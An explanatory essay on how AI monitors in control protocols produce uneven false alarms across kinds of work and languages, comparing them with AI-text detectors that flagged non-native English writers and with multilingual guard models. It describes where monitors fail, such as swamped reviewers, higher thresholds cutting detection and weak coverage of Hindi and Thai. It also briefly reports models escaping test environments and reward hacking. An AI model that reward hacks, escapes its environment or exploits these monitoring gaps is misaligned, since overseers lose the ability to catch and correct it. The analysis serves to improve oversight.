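# Uneven false positive rates in AI monitors and what they mean for control protocols

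## How a monitor raises an alarm, and what an average error rate hides

An AI monitor is a system that scores an AI agent's actions for signs of misbehaviour and raises an alarm when the score is high. The agent is usually a language model running in a loop. It reads a task, writes text or calls a tool such as a code editor or web browser, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished. AI companies now run more of these agents on their own research than their staff could watch. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 running at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that monitors have become the main way to oversee these internal agents.

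A monitor can miss misbehaviour or flag honest work. The usual measure of the second error is the false positive rate, the share of all honest test cases that the monitor flags. A monitor with a low average rate can still flag honest work often in some languages, some kinds of task or long transcripts, and hardly ever in others. Similarly, detectors of AI-written text have flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones.

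Uneven false positive rates matter because an alarm is only one step in a control protocol, the set of rules for what the monitors cover, what happens after an alarm and how much people audit. The protocol's designers want it to work even if the agent is misaligned, meaning that the agent pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### From transcript to review

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a login test keeps failing. The transcript, a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results, grows as the agent works. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by how much of the transcript it sees, at which messages it gives a score, and how it computes that score. The paper's own monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10 and average several attempts at each point. The agent might get a 2 for reading the test file,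 a 2 for rerunning the test, and a 7 for opening a file of stored passwords. If the threshold is 6, the monitor raises an alarm at the password file.

A threshold lower than 6 would catch more misbehaviour but also flag more honest work. Overseers normally choose the threshold using a calibration set, a sample of cases for which they know the right answer. Pramod and colleagues try to catch as much misbehaviour as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of honest transcripts, which they set at 10%.

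The alarm then goes to a human reviewer, who judges whether the flagged behavior is concerning and decides on a response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this process at the leading companies, where much of the monitoring is offline, meaning that the monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. Here the reviewer would see that the test needed a stored password and close the case as a false positive.

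Most alarms never reach a person. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts go on to further review. Automated filters decide which flagged transcripts people see, and they can discard one that the monitor was right to flag. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several such layers at OpenAI, from activation probes to investigating agents. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a human.

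### Kinds of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Developers train it on activations from known cases of misbehaviour and of honest work. Probes take so little compute that they can run on everything. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents them as a way to detect reward hacking in real time. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first stage and pass suspicious cases on to a language model. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes read every layer of the network and classify the question and answer together, while Google DeepMind's read one middle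 layer and classify only the input. Both systems look for misuse by users, so they are evidence about probes in daily use but not about catching a misaligned agent.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model instructed to read a transcript and judge it. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this the most widely adopted approach. They tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, half showing misbehaviour and half showing benign answers to the same requests. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and for most models a lower miss rate came with more false alarms. These monitors answered only yes or no. Without a score, there is no threshold to adjust, and the balance between misses and false alarms depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

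The third design is a trained classifier, a model that developers have fine-tuned to apply fixed labels. Guard models, which label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, are one example. They tend to depend on their own list of harms, and the ones that Pramod and colleagues tried had no category for an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email or a web page. Even with 153,581 training samples, a small model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned improved mostly on misbehaviour that resembled the training data.

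Researchers also classify monitors as black-box or white-box. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* defines a black-box monitor as one that uses only the agent's visible behaviour (its text, written reasoning and tool calls) and a white-box monitor as one that also uses the agent's activations. This distinction matters less for false alarms than it seems to, because in all of these designs what counts as suspicious comes from examples, either labelled cases or the text a language model was trained on. Honest work is liable to score high if it resembles the misbehaviour in those examples or is rare in them.

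### Error rates, base rate and precision

Every case is either misbehaviour or honest, and the monitor either flags it or does not. That gives four counts, which are used to define the other terms: true positives (TP, misbehaviour the monitor flags), false negatives (FN, misbehaviour it misses), false positives (FP, honest cases it flags) and true negatives (TN, honest cases it lets pass).

- False positive rate: f = FP / (FP + TN), the share of honest cases that the monitor flags.
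- Detection rate: d = TP / (TP + FN), the share of misbehaviour that it flags. The miss rate is 1 − d.
- Base rate: b = (TP + FN) / all cases, the share of cases that are misbehaviour.
- Precision: p = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are misbehaviour.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. A monitor that flags 1% of honest work may still be wrong in 99% of its alarms, because honest work so heavily outnumbers misbehaviour. Bayes' rule connects the quantities:

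p = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The top line is the share of all cases that are misbehaviour and set off an alarm. The bottom line adds the honest cases that set one off too. The same rule is simpler in odds:

p / (1 − p) = (d / f) × b / (1 − b)

So an alarm multiplies the prior odds of misbehaviour by d / f. Raising the detection rate from 0.8 to its maximum of 1 improves this ratio by only a quarter, while halving the false positive rate doubles it. Long before there were AI agents to monitor, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects computer break-ins. A university lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, gives an example in which 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector classifies both attacks and valid connections correctly 90% of the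 time. About 92% of its alarms are then false.

Benchmarks hide how low a monitor's precision can be when misbehaviour is rare, because they include many harmful cases for testing. In the main set of Pramod and colleagues, 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful. At that rate, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful transcripts and flags 10% of honest ones has a precision of 89%. On traffic with one case of misbehaviour in a thousand, the same monitor's precision is 0.8%. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common summary of precision and detection, because it also changes with the base rate.

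One in a thousand may well be too high. After its models had got out of their test environments, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for a closer look, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The four models could have left more than four transcripts, but even a thousand would be about one in every 481,000 searched and one in 9,200 of those examined closely.

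### Two groups behind one average

Suppose a monitor with a single threshold reads 10,000 transcripts a day. Of these, 9,000 are routine coding, where the monitor's false positive rate is 0.5%. The other 1,000 are security work, such as testing a company's own systems for weaknesses, where honest work looks much like an attack and the rate is 10%. In both groups, one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, and the monitor detects 80% of those. The figures are invented, and the fractions are averages over many days.

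| | Routine coding | Security work | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts a day | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases of misbehaviour | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 10% | 1.45% |
| False alarms | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| True alarms | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Precision | 14% | 0.8% | 5% |

The average false positive rate of 1.45% is nearly three times the rate for coding and about a seventh of the rate for security work. Security work makes up a tenth of the traffic but produces 69% of the false alarms. The difference in precision matters most to a reviewer. About one coding alarm in 7 is real, compared with one security alarm in 126. Misbehaviour would have to be about twenty times as common in security work, or about one case in 50, for a security alarm to be as likely to be real as a coding alarm.

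An average false positive rate is each group's rate weighted by its share of the honest cases, here 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%. It therefore changes when the mix of work changes, even if the monitor stays the same. If security work had made up 1% of the calibration set, the developers would have measured an average of about 0.6%. If it grew to 20% of the real traffic, the average would be 2.4%.

Real flag rates could also hide a group with a high false positive rate. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, so if nearly all the traffic is honest, their average false positive rate cannot be much above 0.2%. But if 1% of the traffic were a kind of work that the monitors flagged one time in ten, that work alone would produce one flag per thousand transcripts. Only separate figures for each kind of work could show whether such a group exists. Some researchers do report separate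 figures. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of monitors for reward hacking, counts false alarms on honest failures, where the agent tried the task but failed, separately from those on honest successes, and it sets a ceiling of 20% for the failures alone.

### What uneven false alarms do to oversight

False alarms most directly take up reviewers' time. At ten minutes an alarm, the monitor in the example makes about 25 hours of work a day, and nearly 17 of those hours go to security alarms that yield less than one real case. Suppose the team can review only 50 alarms a day and picks them at random. It will find two or three of the eight cases that the monitor caught, and most of those it misses will be in coding, where the monitor was working well. If the monitor flagged security work at the coding rate of 0.5%, the same 50 reviews would find about seven. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent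 Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. That protects the reviewers, but where all alarms share one queue, a single group with many false alarms can fill the reviewers' capacity and delay everyone's agents.

Alarms from the noisy group also lose credibility. A reviewer who handles 20 security alarms a day will see a real one about every six working days, after closing about 125 false ones. The lecture on *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a system or ignore it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. When error rates are uneven, this distrust is hard to correct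 because it is partly justified. The reviewer is right to expect a false alarm from security work, and may therefore dismiss a real one. Time pressure adds to this risk. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents that reviewers must either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

A false alarm pauses somebody's honest work, and the people whose work is paused most often will complain the most. Raising the alarm threshold for them would stop the complaints, but the monitor would also catch less misbehaviour. How much less depends on how far the scores of honest work and misbehaviour overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false positive rate for security work from 10% to 0.5% lowers the detection rate from 80% to about 33%. The monitor would then miss about two in three cases of misbehaviour in work where the agent handles passwords and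 attack code, and where a misaligned agent would have every reason to act. On the same assumption, raising the shared threshold by the same amount for everybody would also lower detection in coding to about 33%, although hardly anyone had complained about the coding alarms.

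## AI-text detectors and non-native English writers

The best-documented example of uneven false alarms comes from schools and universities. An AI-text detector scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text, and labels the text AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The honest cases here are texts that people wrote themselves.

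Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on 91 Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) essays collected from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors' average false positive rate was about 5% on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays it was 61.3%, according to Times Higher Education's article on the published paper, *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023).

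All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays (19.8%), and at least one detector flagged 89 (97.8%). If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays. Adding a second or third detector therefore helped less than it would have with independent errors, which is also a concern when several monitors check the same agent.

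The exam candidates in China and the American eighth-graders differed in age, topic and purpose for writing, as well as in first language. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

### Why plain wording looks machine-made

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads from left to right, and at each point it assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. For a text of N words, w₁ to w_N:

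perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the words. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 4.5. Replacing the third word with a rarer one that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 14, if the other three probabilities stay the same.

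A language model tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability, so its text has low perplexity, and a detector can flag any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. But people with a small English vocabulary also choose probable words. Someone who knows "important" but not "momentous" will write "important", which is the more probable word. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) treats academic English by second-language writers as a distinct register, with recurring features that make it predictable.

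The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. The team found a similar pattern among professional researchers. They compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference whose submission deadline was before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the team controlled for review ratings.

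The team then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell from about 61% to about 12%. Only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from about 5% to about 57%.

ChatGPT made both sets of changes, so the detectors may have flagged some of the simplified essays because of ChatGPT's own phrasing, which complicates the second result. This can't easily explain the first result, because the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the change, even though the essays then contained more AI writing.

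### Newer detectors

An average false positive rate of 61% no longer describes the best detectors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Three of the six admissions cycles came before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, so the team counts any flag in those years as a false positive. GPTZero labelled between 0.1% and 0.3% of these early essays as AI-written with high confidence, depending on the year. Pangram's rate was 0.1% or less.

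Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. But they give no separate rates for these groups, and false positives were so rare that a moderate gap would be hard to see. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the early applicants, which is about 30 people if about half of all applications were early. With so few, a rate twice as high in one group as in the other could easily go unnoticed. A gap of that size would still mean roughly 1% of applicants against 0.5%, a much smaller problem than the one in 2023.

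Other recent tests also found that the best products rarely flag human text, but they did not compare writers by first language. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, capped false positives at 0.5% and found that only Pangram could meet the cap without losing accuracy. The open-source tools in their study misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

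Building a detector for a single exam may be one way to close the gap. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) cites two studies with a large set of essays in which carefully developed detectors showed no bias against non-native English speakers. Hao, who works at the testing organisation ETS, co-wrote both studies. A standardised exam is an easy setting because the questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and developers have many honest essays. A detector trained on those essays can learn what honest second-language writing looks like. Hao cautions that a detector becomes less reliable when conditions differ from those in its training.

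The link between second-language writing and low perplexity is also weaker than it first seemed. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech texts by non-native speakers had no lower perplexity than those by native speakers. Detectors from three families showed no systematic bias against the non-native writers, and current detectors worked well without relying on perplexity. One possible explanation for the perplexity result is that a small vocabulary lowers perplexity while mistakes and unusual phrasing raise it, so the net effect can differ between languages and writers.

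Evidence from professional editing fits that explanation. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native English writers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. Each pair has the same author and content, which avoids the main weakness of comparing Chinese exam candidates with American schoolchildren. Among the documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's word probabilities, from 25% to 32%. The same edits lowered the rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes a text more predictable, which would make a detector that relies on word statistics more likely to flag it.

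Across the 13 openly available detectors in that study, false positive rates on the unedited documents ranged from 0% to 100%. The rates were this extreme partly because the team put every detector's scores on a common scale and used the same threshold of 0.5. The study shows that these detectors respond to style, but it has no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't show that they wrongly flag non-native writers more often.

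The newest difficulty for second-language writers is that detectors can flag them for using AI to correct their English, which they have good reason to do. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an AI had lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether these are false positives depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce. The flags are correct if a journal bans all AI help, but they wrongly accuse authors if it allows AI to improve the language.

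Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three tools on 72 journal abstracts and AI-edited versions of them, and concluded that the errors disproportionately affected non-native authors. Pratama classified authors by the country of their institution. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, a letter about a different study, warn that institution is a poor guide to first language, because many authors at American institutions grew up or trained elsewhere. Such misclassification mixes the two groups and tends to make a real gap look smaller.

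### Dialect and toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments, had a similar problem before ChatGPT. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues showed that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who labelled the training data had rated tweets with features of the dialect as more toxic, and the classifiers learned to do the same. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

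Adding more honest cases from a group, the remedy suggested by the exam detectors, helps only if those cases are labeled correctly. More tweets in African American English, labeled by the same annotators, would have given the classifiers more examples of the same mistake.

The dialect also affects some detectors of AI-written text. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on human texts from many groups of writers. It reports recall, the share of human texts that a detector labels as human. The false positive rates below are 100% minus recall.

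| Detector | Pupils learning English | Other pupils | African American English | Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desklib | 23% | 15% | 80% | 65% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% | 29% | 3% |
| Radar | 37% | 35% | 48% | 28% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% | 2% | 1% |

All four detectors flagged English learners more often than other pupils, by two to eight percentage points. This gap is much smaller than the one from 2023, and the comparison is fairer because both groups were American pupils who wrote persuasive essays for standardised assessments. The dialect gap is larger than the gap for English learners in three of the four detectors, though the dialect samples come from separate collections and may differ in other ways.

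The kind of text affected false positive rates more than the kind of writer did. ZipPy flagged around 80% of the pupils' essays and almost none of the dialect samples, which are mostly short online messages. Desklib flagged the dialect samples much more often than the essays. Testing only one of these detectors, or only one kind of text, would have given a misleading estimate of how often detectors flag human writing.

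### What carries over to monitors of agents

Detectors and monitors have no direct evidence of who wrote an essay or what an agent is trying to do, so they rely on proxies. For example, a detector might treat low perplexity as a sign of AI authorship, and a monitor in the login example might treat opening a file of stored passwords as a sign of theft. A group has a high false positive rate when its innocent cases often have the proxy feature, even if misbehaviour is no more common in that group than in others.

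Predictable wording, which AI-text detectors treat as a sign of AI authorship, is unlikely to help a monitor of AI agents, because a language model writes the agent's messages whoever the user is. The user's language can still affect how accurate the monitor is, since the transcript includes prompts and documents, and some guard models have different error rates in different languages.

The gap in false positive rates between non-native and native English writers varies with the detector and the texts. Studies of roughly the same question have found gaps of more than 50 percentage points, gaps of a few points, and no gap at all. A high false positive rate for security work in one company's monitor would therefore be weak evidence about another company's monitor, but a good reason to run the same test there.

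A gap in false positive rates can persist after developers account for its obvious cause. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran an old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference remained after they allowed for perplexity, post length, word length and sentence length, and it was slightly larger when they cut every post to 300 words. Forum membership is only a rough sign of autism, and some of the newer posts could be AI-written. Similarly, a developer who stopped a monitor from reacting to password files would still have to measure its false positive rate on security work.

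False positives are also harder to measure for monitors of agents than for AI-text detectors. Nearly all the false positive rates above come from tests on texts written before November 2022 or not long after, which are almost certainly human. There is no equivalent date before which all agents were honest, so somebody has to read a transcript to establish that it contains no misbehaviour. That person may be suspicious of the same features as the monitor, as the annotators of the tweets were.

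### Whether a false alarm about an AI wrongs anybody

The most obvious difference is that a detector flags a person's work, while a monitor flags an AI's. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor named Hahn, who noticed over a semester that Turnitin's detector was much more likely to flag international students. One of them had to clear up the matter by showing Hahn drafts and highlighted PDFs in a video meeting. Liang and colleagues warned that an accusation damages a student's reputation even if the university later withdraws it. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* adds that the tools are most likely to flag the people who would be hurt most by an accusation.

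An agent has no degree or reputation to lose, and it can resume where it stopped after a pause. Whether AI systems have interests that a pause could harm is an open question, but very few people would compare such a harm to a false accusation of cheating. An automated filter discards most false alarms about agents before they cause a pause, so these mistakes waste only a little computing time. On this view, an uneven false positive rate is an engineering problem rather than a matter of fairness.

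That is a good argument for tolerating more false alarms from monitors than a university could accept from a detector. It works less well once an alarm stops an agent, because somebody is usually waiting for the result. Suppose an engineer gives an agent 20 tasks a day, and every alarm pauses the agent for half an hour. At the 0.5% false positive rate from the earlier example of routine coding, the engineer loses half an hour every ten working days. A colleague in security work, where the rate is 10%, loses an hour every day. The colleague has done nothing wrong and can avoid the alarms only by doing a different job or giving up the agent.

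These delays are much less serious than an accusation of cheating, but they repeatedly fall on the same people because of a feature of their honest work. The detectors were unfair for the same reason. The engineer did not write the transcript and may not know why the agent opened a particular file, so in this respect is worse placed than Hahn's student, who could show how the essay was written.

False alarms from some monitors do cast suspicion on people, such as customers flagged by the misuse probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If such a monitor flags one group's honest requests more often than other groups', the comparison with students applies directly.

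False alarms also take up reviewers' time. This can harm people who have never used the agent, since a reviewer busy with a false alarm may be too late to stop a real attack on somebody else's system.

The objection is right that the agent has little to complain of, but it leaves out everyone else affected. The harm does differ in kind from that of a false accusation against a student. A monitor's false alarms mostly waste time, and a company can measure that loss for each group of users and partly offset it, for instance by adding reviewers who know the group's work. A university has no comparable way to compensate a student it has falsely accused.

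## False alarms across languages

The writers whom AI-text detectors wrongly flagged were writing in English, but monitors may also have to judge text in other languages. Most of the evidence on how language affects their errors comes from guard models and from AI judges, which are language models that researchers prompt to rate another model's behaviour.

### How a language becomes a warning sign

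Developers have far more labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts in English than in other languages, so they translate the English ones. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) note in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that two recent guard models, covering 17 and 119 languages, rely substantially on machine translations of English data.

A guard model can raise false alarms in a language if all its training prompts in that language are harmful. Astroware AI, which makes the HaloGuard models, at first translated only harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. If every Chinese prompt in the training data is harmful, the script alone predicts the label, so the classifier can fit the data without learning what the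 sentences mean. Such a guard would catch nearly every harmful Chinese prompt, so it would score very well on a test that counted only misses.

Harmless translations remove this shortcut, but too many of them cause the opposite error. When they made up about two-thirds of HaloGuard's data, the guard missed more harmful prompts in English.

Translation can also spoil individual examples. Some language models refuse to translate harmful prompts, so HaloGuard's developers typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language. One refusal, written in Swahili, ended up in the data as a harmless prompt. Models also tend to turn slang into polished prose, and a guard can then mistake the tone for a sign of harm or safety. Checking the translations with another model doesn't always help, because the checker can itself have a very high false positive rate in a given language. In a trial with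 Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that manual review had found accurate.

Some translations change a prompt's meaning. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to rate 945 translated prompts from MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A guard trained on this example would learn to treat warming up a car as dangerous.

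A correctly translated prompt can stop being harmful, because some harms depend on local context. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts that models had handled very differently from the English versions. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American Social Security numbers. Translating English prompts also can't produce examples of harms that exist only elsewhere, such as a local insult or a breach of a national law.

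### HaloGuard in 17 languages

To remove the script cue, HaloGuard's developers paired each kind of harmful English prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, using much of the same vocabulary, and translated both into 46 languages. They tested the guard on PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language benchmark made up largely of translations checked by people. The guard has two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

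| Language | False positives, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Misses, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

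The paper labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but they appear to cover only Hindi and Thai, respectively. The benchmark includes no other languages from those groups, and the paper's overall averages are consistent with this reading.

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the fix "only partial" and says that every other language group has far more false positives than English. The English rate in that comparison, 4.3%, comes from seven benchmarks other than PolyGuardPrompts. On PolyGuardPrompts, the small model's English rate is 22.1%, and its rates for Arabic and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are within a percentage point of that. Non-Latin script in general therefore no longer seems to trigger the guard. The problem remains in Hindi and Thai, where the small model flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts.

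The small model's error rates also depend heavily on the test. In English, it had 4.3% false positives and 9.5% misses on the seven benchmarks, compared with 22.1% and 0.3% on PolyGuardPrompts. That gap in false positives is larger than the gap between English and any other language in the table except Hindi and Thai.

The guard's false positive and miss rates are both higher in those two languages than in English, so it isn't simply too sensitive. An alarm from the small model multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by about 4.5 in English (0.997 / 0.221) but only by about 1.4 in Hindi (0.942 / 0.685). A higher threshold for Hindi would reduce false positives but raise a miss rate that is already much higher than in English.

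The paper attributes the guard's weaker results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to thin training data, especially a small share of harmful examples. Its figures don't support this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, and the guard does much better in those languages. The average amount of data per language is also similar across these groups, at 1.3% to 1.7% of the total, so the number of training examples in a language is evidently a poor guide to how well a guard will work in it. The paper also mentions that the developers held back more data for testing in languages with few resources, which may have contributed. Other possible causes are poor translations and the underlying model's weaker ability in Hindi and Thai, but the paper tests neither.

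### Guards that rarely flag anything

A low false positive rate can mean that a guard is accurate, or that it hardly ever raises an alarm. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) compared 11 guards on a benchmark with 13 language settings, including separate ones for French in France and in Canada. Its rules come from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines. Language models wrote the test queries directly in each language instead of translating them. Some of the rules cover conduct that general lists of harms often leave out, such as hiding that an AI produced something when the law requires a label.

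The plain queries either break a rule or ask about the same subject for a legitimate purpose. The refined queries hide the violation in a professional or bureaucratic request, and their harmless counterparts mention the forbidden practice but ask for something lawful. The table shows six of the 11 guards and BabelGuard, the team's own model.

| Guard | False positives, plain | Misses, plain | False positives, refined | Misses, refined |
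| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omni-moderation | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 3% | 66% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 6% | 56% | 0% | 96% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 22% | 33% | 2% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 46% | 54% | 45% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 27% | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| BabelGuard, 7B | 6% | 1% | 19% | 3% |

Nine of the 11 guards flagged at most 2% of the harmless refined queries, but eight of those nine missed at least 79% of the violations. OpenAI's Omni-moderation had no false positives, so it would look perfect if judged on that measure alone. The smallest Llama Guard flagged harmless queries about as often as violations, so its alarms were almost no help in telling them apart.

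The comparison favours the last two guards because Zhao and colleagues gave them the relevant rule with each query, while the others had only their built-in definitions of harm. BabelGuard had also been trained on queries about the same rules. Even so, a company that used one of the other guards to enforce local rules would get the same lack of alerts.

Giving a guard the local rule seems to reduce both false positives and misses, which a change of threshold cannot do. Zhao and colleagues tested an early version of BabelGuard on rules they had left out of its training. Supplying the rule cut false positives on plain queries from 16% to 9% and misses from 35% to 23%. On refined queries, false positives fell from 6% to 4% and misses from 44% to 28%.

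These rates pool all 13 language settings, so the false positive rate in one language could be much higher. The only scores given by language are BabelGuard's F1 scores, which don't separate false positives from false negatives. On refined queries, they range from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese. The labels are also uncertain. Five language models supplied them, and human annotators agreed with about 83% of the labels on refined queries.

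### When one language gets both errors

Sabadin and colleagues argue that automated systems produce both false positives and misses because they judge a message by its wording rather than by what it does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is sinister if an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless if an older sister sends it while planning a surprise present.

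One study tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, on harmful messages and similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse at separating the two kinds of message than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

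One system had its highest false positive rate and its highest miss rate in the same language. The team also found that the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated if researchers report only false positives. This happens when the system recognises so little of the language that it flags hardly anything, harmful or not.

Comparing false positives and misses across languages helps show what has gone wrong. If languages with many false positives have few misses, and vice versa, the likely cause is how much of each language the system covers or where its scores fall relative to the threshold. HaloGuard's original script cue would have produced this pattern. If both error rates are high in the same language, as they now are for HaloGuard in Hindi and Thai, the system is failing to tell harmful text from harmless text.

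Poor performance in a language does not necessarily carry over from one system to another. Arabic was among the worst languages for the systems in this study, but HaloGuard did about as well in Arabic as in Chinese. The studies used different tests, which may explain part of the difference.

### A hard language or a hard prompt

A high error rate in Swahili might come from the language itself or from a few prompts that go wrong in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with item response theory, which exam designers use to tell a candidate's ability apart from the difficulty of the questions. In this study the candidates are chat models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe refusal counts as a correct answer. The probability that model j safely refuses prompt i in language L is:

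P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

- θⱼ is the model's general ability to refuse harmful prompts, and δⱼL is the change in that ability in language L.
- βᵢ is the difficulty of the prompt in English, and γL is the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt.
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.
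- αᵢ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

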